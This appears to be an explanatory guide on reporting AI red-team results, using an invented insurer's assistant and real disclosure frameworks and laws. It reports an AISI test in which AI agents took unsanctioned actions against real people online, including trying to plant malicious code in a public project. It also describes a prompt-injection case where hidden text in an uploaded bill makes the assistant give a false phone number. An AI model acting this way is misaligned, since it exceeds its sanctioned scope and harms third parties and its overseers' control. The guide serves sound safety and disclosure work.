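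| Do testers' resources match an adversary's? | A comparison | "A determined attacker could spend far longer than three weeks" |
| Who may see the reports, and why are details withheld? | An access rule | A list of readers, with reasons |
| How will someone check that a fix works? | A test for closing findings | The number of reruns and new wordings |

The question about acceptable risk is the most awkward. If nobody set a threshold before testing, executives can choose one afterwards that the results meet. The team can't fix this later, but it can report that nobody set a threshold in advance and ask for one before the next round.

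Most of the answers belong in the campaign record, because a report that covered the whole question bank would be too long. The bank includes a question about whether someone could reproduce the exercise, but none about how often a particular finding recurs, how many attempts failed or how the judge reached a verdict. Feffer and colleagues built the bank from published cases and earlier research and left its evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use it write better reports.

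### Ranking findings when nobody knows how common they are

Many companies rank risks by scoring severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A red team has no measured likelihood to use. Suppose the insurer's team scores F-07, the advice to stop a prescribed medicine, 5 for severity and guesses 1 for likelihood. It scores F-03, the wrong appeal deadline, 2 for severity and guesses 4 for likelihood. F-03 then ranks first, by 8 to 5. If the team had guessed 2 instead of 1 for F-07, F-07 would have ranked first, so the order depends on the score the team knows least about.

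It is safer to rank by severity and then say how common the lesser harm would have to be to overturn the ranking. F-03 does more total damage than F-07 if:

prevalence of F-03 / prevalence of F-07 > average cost of F-07 / average cost of F-03

In the earlier calculation, an F-07 failure cost $10,000 on average. If a wrong deadline costs a member $150 on average, because most members never appeal or notice the mistake in time, F-03 would cost more in total than F-07 if it were more than about 67 times as common. Based on the insurer's rough estimates, it was 167 times as common. But if members asked about stopping medicines four times as often as the team assumed, F-03 would be only 42 times as common, and F-07 would cost more.

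So the report's writers can't settle which of the two does more damage overall. They can put F-07 first for its severity and warn the product owner that F-03 may matter more in total. Many people would also refuse to trade strokes against money at any ratio, so executives should decide how to weigh the two rather than rely on a formula.

F-01 and F-07 are both graded high, so severity can't determine their order. In F-01, the assistant tells people with emergency symptoms to get approval before going to hospital. Its recorded message fails in 10 of 50 reruns and F-07's in 6 of 50, but the intervals (11% to 33% and 6% to 24%) overlap too much to rank the findings by failure rate. The team puts F-01 first because there may be less time to correct the mistake. A member with chest pain may have less than an hour, while a member who stops her blood thinner may speak to a pharmacist the next day.

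Microsoft suggests that teams prioritize harms for later rounds by their severity and the contexts in which they are more likely to surface. If the insurer puts the assistant on its appeals page, F-03 should move up the list for the next round. Repairs can follow a different order. Correcting a deadline takes an engineer ten minutes, so it need not wait for a harder repair.

### Choosing examples that don't mislead

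An example makes a finding easier to understand than a rate does, but readers tend to remember it as normal behaviour, so the report needs to explain why it was chosen. The insurer's team illustrates F-07 with attempt A-1187 and writes: "This is the clearest of nine harmful replies. The same message got a safe reply in 44 of 50 reruns." The team prints one of the safe replies underneath, which shows engineers what the assistant does when it works and executives that the harmful reply wasn't the usual one.

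If the team wants to show how the nine harmful replies vary, it can draw two at random instead of choosing the worst. A random draw from the failures doesn't show how often failures occur, so the report has to keep the counts beside the examples.

Screenshots need particular care because people forward them without the surrounding text. The team can write the attempt number, the build and the words "red-team test" inside the image.

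### Content warnings and access to transcripts

Microsoft advises teams to consider a content warning when a report includes problematic material. A specific warning, such as "Two transcripts describe self-harm", is more useful than a general one because it lets readers decide whether to open them. People soon click past "may contain sensitive content". The summary page can usually omit such passages, since the product owner can understand F-07 from a one-line description.

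The raw log is another matter. It holds attacks that may still work, material that could distress readers and the names of testers, some of whom have annoyed powerful colleagues. The question bank asks who will have access to reports, and when and why, and it asks teams to justify whatever they withhold. The invented insurer settles on this:

| Reader | What they can open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
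| Executives and product owner | The one-page report; transcripts on request | They decide on the risk, and may want to check the summary |
| Engineers | Full transcripts for the findings they own | They need the exact input and output |
| Red team | Everything | They compare findings and reopen closed ones |
| Auditor | Everything, with testers' names replaced by codes | They need to trace each claim and find one person's habits |

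The link in the report leads to a page where a reader can request access, and the system records who opens what. If access is so restricted that nobody can check the summary against the full log, the summary may be too gentle or too alarming. So at least one reader outside both the red team and the product team should always be able to open the full log.

### Sentences that claim too much

Each faulty sentence in this table comes from accurate data in the invented case.

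| Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|
| 3.75% of answers are harmful. | 90 of 2,400 adversarial attempts produced harmful output; this does not estimate members' experience. |
| The assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines 12% of the time. | One recorded message brought dangerous advice in 6 of 50 runs on build 14. |
| We have fixed F-07. | On build 15 the recorded message brought no harmful reply in 50 runs, but two of 20 rewordings still failed. F-07 remains open. |
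| The assistant is safe on dental claims. | Testers sent 300 messages about dental claims, and the judge marked no reply as harmful. Members may ask different questions. |
| F-07 is our most common serious problem. | F-07 has more recorded examples than F-03, partly because testers tried it six times as often. |
| The assistant cannot handle payments safely. | The team did not test payments. |

The first two faulty sentences present a fact about a test as a fact about the product. The sound versions keep the count, the thing counted and the system together, so someone who copies only that sentence into a slide also copies the conditions. A report with three qualifications in every sentence would be unreadable, so the team can save the full form for numbers and for claims that something is fixed or safe, since those are what readers repeat.

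It also helps to show what kind of evidence supports a claim. Janssen's scale grades assumptions as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. On that scale, the 50 clean reruns of build 15 are "tested" and the estimate of six F-07 cases per 100,000 conversations is "inferred". A developer's unsupported assurance that its other customers are unaffected would be "asserted", a grade Janssen says a board shouldn't accept as good enough for a decision.

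### A one-page report

The invented insurer's team writes this report after it has retested build 15 and before it has tested build 16.

| **Red-team report: member chat assistant, 14 April (invented example)** | |
|---|---|
| **Decision needed** | By 24 April: open the assistant to all members on 1 May, start with a small pilot, or wait. |
| **System and scope** | Build 14, on the test copy of the website, with filters on. Questions in English about cover, claims and medicines. Members would get build 16, which we have not tested. |
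| **Method and effort** | Eight testers, including a nurse and a pharmacist, spent three weeks trying to make the assistant fail. 90 of their 2,400 attempts produced harmful output. This does not estimate how often members will get harmful answers. |
| **F-01, high severity** | Tells people with emergency symptoms to get approval before going to hospital. 5 of 12 attempts. One message, rerun: 10 of 50 harmful (95% interval 11% to 33%). |
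| **F-07, high severity** | Tells members to stop a prescribed medicine. 9 of 60 attempts. One message, rerun: 6 of 50 harmful (6% to 24%). |
| **F-03, medium severity** | Gives the wrong deadline for appeals. 2 of 10 attempts; not rerun. May affect far more members than F-07, but nobody has measured either. |
| **Other findings** | Four medium, five low. See the full list. |
| **Not tested** | Payments; other languages; build 16. The developer does not disclose its filter version. |
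| **Fixes** | F-01: fixed reply for emergency symptoms, not yet retested. F-07: open. Build 15 passed 50 reruns of the original message but failed on two of 20 rewordings; build 16 has a wider rule. F-03: deadline corrected, not yet retested. |
| **Next round** | 20 to 23 April: all three findings on build 16, with new wordings and ordinary questions. |
| **Raw data** | Attempt log, restricted; ask the red-team lead. Two transcripts describe self-harm. |
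| **Thanks** | To the eight testers, whose names appear in the full report with their permission. |

The page gives the product owner a reason to wait ten days, because the build that members would use will have results by 23 April. It doesn't recommend an option. The insurer doesn't ask its red team for recommendations, because a team that has argued for a launch will find it harder to report the next fault. Some companies will want a recommendation anyway, since the red team often knows the system best. The product owner writes on a separate sheet that she will approve a pilot if build 16 passes and require a new review if the developer changes the model.

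### A published result: 10 runs out of 122

The same questions about units and conditions apply to results from much more experienced testers. *Incident Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026, covers a test in which AI agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer spotted the code and refused it.

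Dividing 19 by 122 gives about 16%, but this isn't the share of runs that contained such an action, because one run can contain several. AISI also states that the 19 actions were a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. In the insurer's terms, they are closer to 19 harmful outputs than to 19 findings.

Runs are a better unit, but the rate still depends on which runs a reader counts:

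| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Mythos 5, from Anthropic | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% |

AISI gives the totals, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs out of 43. The overall 8% is not the rate for any particular model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and it had behaved the same way, it would have produced about 26 such runs instead of the 10 observed. The zero for the other five models is weak reassurance, because they had about nine runs each on average, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

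Even the 21% is uncertain. A Wilson interval would put it between 11% and 35%, but that assumes the runs were independent, and they may not have been. According to AISI, one agent left public messages and reusable material that later agents found and used, so some of the nine runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one did.

The test conditions also limit the claim. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. In a number of runs, it had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go out of bounds to solve the task. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. These conditions don't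 fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

A sound summary would be "In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber classifiers off, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them with one model." "AI agents attack real people in 8% of runs" would be faulty, because AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. AISI does claim that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and the evidence supports that. This evidence was enough for AISI to stop the related tests within an hour of the alert, without waiting for a rate.

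Two later percentages are easy to confuse with these. AISI simulated similar attacks, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These figures count completed attacks on simulated targets, again with the classifiers off, whereas the July figures count any unsanctioned action on the real internet. The 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't mean that the model got worse after its 3% in July. AISI says the main limitation is that models may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently.

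The July test left open whether vague instructions were the whole problem, and the simulation did help with that question. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions were evidently not the only cause, at least for that model.

The other percentage is much higher. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed a transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Unlike the 21%, which is a share of whole runs, the 83% is a share of continuations from a single moment in one of those runs. That makes the 83% closer to a reproduction rate, like the insurer's 12% for A-1187.

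The wording about harm also varies. In August, AISI wrote that its investigation had "not identified any resulting real-world harm", and that some actions had a limited real-world effect. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". All three statements can be true if an impact isn't necessarily a harm. But the August wording is the best model for a red-team report, because it is limited to what the investigators found and allows for harm they may have missed.

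When a report only promises repairs, its readers also need a follow-up, and AISI provided a good example. Its August report described tighter network controls and live monitoring that the institute was still building. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

### What managers should measure

Once reports arrive regularly, someone will want to set a target, most obviously for fewer findings. Suppose an executive at the invented insurer asks for no more than eight next quarter, down from 12. The testing manager could meet that target by giving testers one week instead of three, or by leaving out medicines. She could also meet it without changing the tests, by merging more findings as duplicates. The Technology Coalition's worry about criticism of high counts applies inside companies too.

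A target also changes what people tell the testers. An engineer who expects to be blamed for each finding has little reason to mention the part of the system that worries him most. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's earlier warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may reduce the information people share about possible weaknesses.

Rewarding testers for more findings doesn't solve the problem either. Feffer and colleagues note that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. A bonus for each finding would encourage this and give testers a reason to report one weakness as three.

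Measures of what happens after a finding are harder to improve by testing less. They have their own faults:

| Measure | What it rewards | How people can distort it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix, by severity | Prompt repairs | Rushing out narrow patches; lowering the severity; leaving hard cases out of the average | Only a tester can close a finding; report open cases with their age |
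| Recurrence after a fix | Repairs that last | Retesting gently, or only with the original message | Fix the number of reruns and new wordings in advance |
| Share of planned subjects tested | Broad testing | A few token attempts at each subject | Set a minimum effort for each |
| Share of planted faults found | Skilled testing | Planting easy faults | Have outsiders plant them |

Time to fix is most misleading when it covers only closed findings. Suppose the insurer closes 10 of its 12 findings in a median of nine days, and the other two, F-01 and F-07, have been open for 60 days. A reported median of nine days would be accurate, but it would leave out the two findings that could kill someone. Closing them would raise the median, so the most important repairs would make the result look worse. The report can avoid this by listing every open high-severity finding with its age and owner.

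How often a team sees repaired faults recur depends heavily on how thoroughly it retests them. If a repaired fault still appears in 2% of runs, ten reruns will miss it 82% of the time and 100 reruns only 13% of the time. A team that cut its reruns from 100 to ten would therefore appear to have much more durable repairs. Testing new wordings matters as much as the number of reruns. The repair of F-07 would have counted as lasting on build 15 if the team had rerun only the pharmacist's message. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

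A fault can also return when nobody has been careless, for instance because the outside developer updated its model. The insurer should record the cause of each recurrence before anyone's bonus depends on it. It should also report counts instead of percentages, because with 12 findings a single recurrence moves the rate from zero to 8%.

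## Sharing findings with developers, regulators and the public

The fictional insurer can rewrite its assistant's instructions, but if finding F-07 (advice to stop a prescribed medicine) comes from the underlying model, only the outside developer can fix it for everyone who uses the model. The insurer then has to explain the finding to engineers who have never seen its log.

With a request ID, those engineers can find only the original exchange. They don't have the nurse's verdict, the insurer's policy or the results of the 50 reruns, and they may already be working on a newer version of the model. If they try the prompt once and get a safe reply, they may close the report.

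The insurer can make this less likely by first sending the message 50 times to the developer's model without the insurer's system prompt, documents and filters. If the bad advice still appears, the developer can reproduce it. If it doesn't, the fault probably depends on something the insurer added, and the report has to include those additions too. A fault in the bare model may exist in every product built on it, so other customers may need a warning, and only the developer knows who they are.

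### Telling the developer first

Software security has a routine for sharing findings, called *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reports from outsiders have improved software security and made companies release repairs much sooner.

The routine fits AI poorly because a repair may only make a harmful reply rarer, so the two sides can disagree about whether the work is finished. Unannounced updates can also stop the reporter from reproducing the flaw. The insurer and its developer could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance what counts as a repair, such as 299 clean runs of the recorded message and a set number of new wordings.

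They also need someone to settle disputes about what counts as a flaw. During a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, testers received a description of the model's purpose and limits and had to submit statistically valid reports. An independent panel ruled on disagreements. The insurer and the developer could ask a physician they both trust to rule on any disagreement over F-07.

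### What twelve reporting systems collect

Some attacks work on several companies' models, and the person who finds one usually has to tell each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four are run by AI developers, and most of the rest are public databases of AI failures or are run by security organisations. The table shows five of the 12. CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and ATLAS is a collection of attacks on AI kept by the American non-profit MITRE.

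| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Accepts reports about |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | Anthropic's systems |
| CERT | 13 | 23–29 | Any system |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | Any system |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | Any system |

A researcher reporting one flaw to OpenAI, CERT and MITRE would have to fill in at least 32 required fields, repeating much of the information.

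Reporting forms often omit details that engineers need. Most reporting systems collected only the model's name, or left other details to a free-text box. Developers said they also need the version, the channel through which the reporter reached the model, and the reporter's location, because local laws differ. People can use Claude, for example, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, which helps them decide how urgent it is, but only CERT and Google asked for this.

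Only three of the 12 reporting systems surveyed accepted anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed. The survey describes the forms as they were between July 2025 and January 2026. One entry, from the OECD, was a framework that the public couldn't yet use to submit reports.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting any AI flaw to several organisations at once. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and universities. Red teamers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People filing reports wanted a short form, while those receiving them wanted a thorough one.

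The compromise is a form of up to 30 fields, most of them optional. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which fields appear next. The paper lists six required fields, which the invented insurer might complete like this:

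| Required field | Entry for F-07 |
|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | The red-team lead's work address |
| System identification | The model's dated version, reached through the developer's programming interface |
| Flaw classification | The closest category to unsafe medical advice |
| Description | Tells a member to stop her blood thinner until an appeal is decided |
| Impact categories | Physical harm |
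| Timestamp | 11 March, 14:20, with the time zone |

Elsewhere the paper describes contact details as optional, so the identifier presumably needn't reveal who the reporter is.

An engineer can't rerun an attempt from these six fields alone, so the insurer should also fill in the optional fields for steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers and statistical results. The insurer should be more careful with the prevalence field, which the paper's sample report fills with "uncommon", because nobody has measured how common F-07 is.

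FLARE-AI produces the report in JSON, a text format in which every value has a label, so software can find the model's version without interpreting a paragraph. It also offers JSON-LD, which links the labels to shared definitions so that different organisations' software interprets them the same way. FLARE-AI can convert the report to the layout a recipient uses. When a report names a model, the software suggests the model's developer and other suitable recipients. The reporter can choose among them or download the file without sending it, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

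Labelled fields can still contain misleading entries. In the paper's sample report, the version field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage, appear only in the description. Software that relied on the version field would miss them. The sample is also marked as a case of real harm, although its discovery method is "testing". That label may be defensible, because the attack extracted confidential details of the models, but a test result can easily enter a database as an incident this way.

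Nobody has yet tested whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage (sorting reports by urgency), and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. They fixed confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options after sessions with red teamers, but this doesn't show that the form works better than existing ones. Most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European. Easier reporting could also create more work for recipients, since security researchers warned of large numbers of reports that differ by only a few words.

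### Full detail, a redacted summary or a delay

The insurer also has to decide what to tell the public. More detail lets outsiders verify a finding but may also help someone exploit it.

| Choice | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail now | They can rerun the attempt and dispute the verdict | A working attack | The harm is mainly accidental, or the attack is already public |
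| Redacted summary | Whether the method and counts support the claim | A hint about where to look | The flaw has no repair yet, or many products share it |
| Full detail later | Everything, if the tested version still exists | An attack on any system still without the repair | A repair is under way and has a date |

Nobody gains much by tricking an assistant into giving them bad medical advice, so the insurer in the invented campaign could publish the pharmacist's message from F-07 in full once it has told the developer. Other companies could then use the message to test their own products. In F-05, hidden text in an uploaded medical bill makes the assistant give out a false telephone number for the claims office. The insurer's assistant isn't open to members yet, but a scammer could try the same text on another company's customers. The insurer should therefore publish a summary of F-05 now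 and the exact text after the repair.

Redaction can also hide embarrassing results, so readers need to know why something is missing. Under California's law on advanced AI models, reproduced in the public AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The law sensibly requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full text for five years.

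A team that isn't subject to this law can adopt the same practice. It can also publish a hash of the full record alongside the summary, so that anyone who later reads the full record can confirm that nobody has changed it since. The hash can't show that the record is accurate, so a trusted outsider should read the full version before publication.

A delay in publishing needs an end date, because a promise to publish "once it is fixed" gives a slow developer no reason to hurry. The sample FLARE-AI report includes a plan to disclose within 30 days. The insurer chooses 60 days for F-05, because a model may take longer to repair than ordinary software. It will publish sooner if the attack appears elsewhere and extend the deadline only if the developer gives a reason in writing.

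### Material that is illegal to hold or send

Testers sometimes can't lawfully save an output, let alone share it, mainly when it is child sexual abuse material, whether real or synthetic. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a matter of *strict liability*, meaning a person can commit the offence without intending any wrong, so even keeping the material as evidence or submitting it in a report may be illegal. The survey found guidance on this in only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, although Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

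If a reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI blocks the ordinary report and directs them to specialist bodies. Child-safety experts suggested the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They also recommended showing a warning when someone selects a related category, such as harm to children, because reporters may classify the same case differently.

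These experts had suggested two separate reports. One would give the evidence to the specialist body, following that body's instructions, and the other would go to FLARE-AI without the prompt or the image. Some also wanted to remove free-text boxes from the FLARE-AI report, because a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content. The outright block protects reporters better, but the developer then has to learn about the flaw in some other way.

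A red team should get a procedure from a lawyer before testing starts, since the rules depend on where the testers work. At the invented insurer, a tester who comes across such material stops at once and calls a named lawyer. She doesn't take a screenshot, copy the output or forward it to a colleague. The lawyer decides where to report it and what to do about the automatic log, which may already have saved the output. The testers shouldn't decide this themselves, because both keeping and deleting evidence can cause legal trouble.

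The team's own record then contains only the attempt number, the time, the model's version and the reference number from the specialist body. This is an exception to the rule of saving every output in full, and it means nobody on the team can judge the output again. The team also should not rerun the attempt to get a reproduction rate, because each successful run could create more illegal material.

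### What system cards tell the public

The public learns about red teaming of the largest models mainly from system cards. Readers should look for who tested the model, which version they had, how long they spent, what they found and what the developer changed. Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra include examples of each. The last column gives the minimum that California requires of large developers.

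| Question | Example from a 2026 card | California's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Opus 5: an automated attacker for computer use; attacks from a public contest for another benchmark | The extent to which outside evaluators took part |
| Which version? | Opus 4.6: separate results with and without extended thinking | The model's release date |
| How long? | Opus 5: 200 tries at each of 14 computer-use scenarios | Nothing specific |
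| With what result? | Opus 5: in one setup, 11 of 2,800 tries succeeded, all in one scenario | A summary of results on catastrophic risks |
| What changed? | GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods | Other steps taken under the developer's safety framework |

When software carries out the attacks, the number of attempts is more informative than the number of days, because a program might make ten or a million attempts in an hour. For human testers, readers need to know how many hours they worked and what level of access they had.

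The cards also give different kinds of evidence about repairs. Anthropic compares results with safeguards on and off, which tests a general defence, while OpenAI retests known jailbreaks, which is closer to the insurer's retest of F-07. To check whether a particular flaw was fixed, a reader would need the original failure rate, the change made and the retest result together.

A card should also correct earlier figures that turn out to be wrong, as the Opus 4.6 card did for attacks on Opus 4.5.

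The examples contain more detail than California requires. A large developer could comply with a summary that omits the settings tested and the effort spent. The requirement also covers only catastrophic risks, so much of what the cards disclose about prompt injection is probably voluntary under this act.

### Reporting a test and reporting an incident

A planned event, such as the release of a model, usually triggers a duty to report testing, even if nothing has gone wrong. Where there is a duty to report incidents, it applies once one occurs, whatever the tests showed. F-07 hasn't harmed a member, so it isn't an incident in the usual sense.

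The main new rules apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The invented insurer isn't covered, but its developer may be. These are the main duties:

| Rules | Reporting on tests | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on the market | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
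| California, since 1 January 2026 | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, by the day of release | Within 15 days of discovery |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Published documents on risk management | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | The same summaries as California, in machine-readable form; a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred |

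In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. Companies that sign the code must send the AI Office a Model Report on how they assessed and reduced the risks (ALLAI, 2025).

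The code's incident reports contain different information, which Future of Life Institute (2025) lists as the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It also has to watch outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, instead of relying only on its own testers to find incidents.

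California's act took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Bad advice about a blood thinner falls outside this definition because it would harm one member at a time. Other laws, such as those on insurance or medical products, could still apply.

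The act recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: an injury that results from unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), harm from a catastrophic risk, and an injury that results from loss of control. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it, such as a red-team test that tries to make the model deceive its developer. If the model did the same unprompted in ordinary work, the developer might have 15 days to report it.

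Some alarming events in tests fit neither duty well, so they may have no legal reporting route. In the British AI Security Institute's July 2026 security test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, but the institute identified no resulting harm, so California's three kinds of incident that involve harm wouldn't apply. The fourth would depend on whether a model had deceived its developer, but the institute was running the test, not a developer.

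The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also separates the two duties, with one section on transparency and another on reporting. From January 2027, developers will have to publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the audit more narrowly, as a check on whether developers followed the act's transparency rules and their own safety frameworks. Auditors may see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but the act doesn't require them to rerun any attacks. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer published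 its test results without establishing that the tests were any good.

The public will see more about tests than about incidents. Developers in California and Illinois must publish their assessment summaries, and those in Illinois must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, combined information about them each year from 2027, and Illinois from 2029. Readers may not be able to tell from this combined information whether a flaw described in a system card later hurt anyone.
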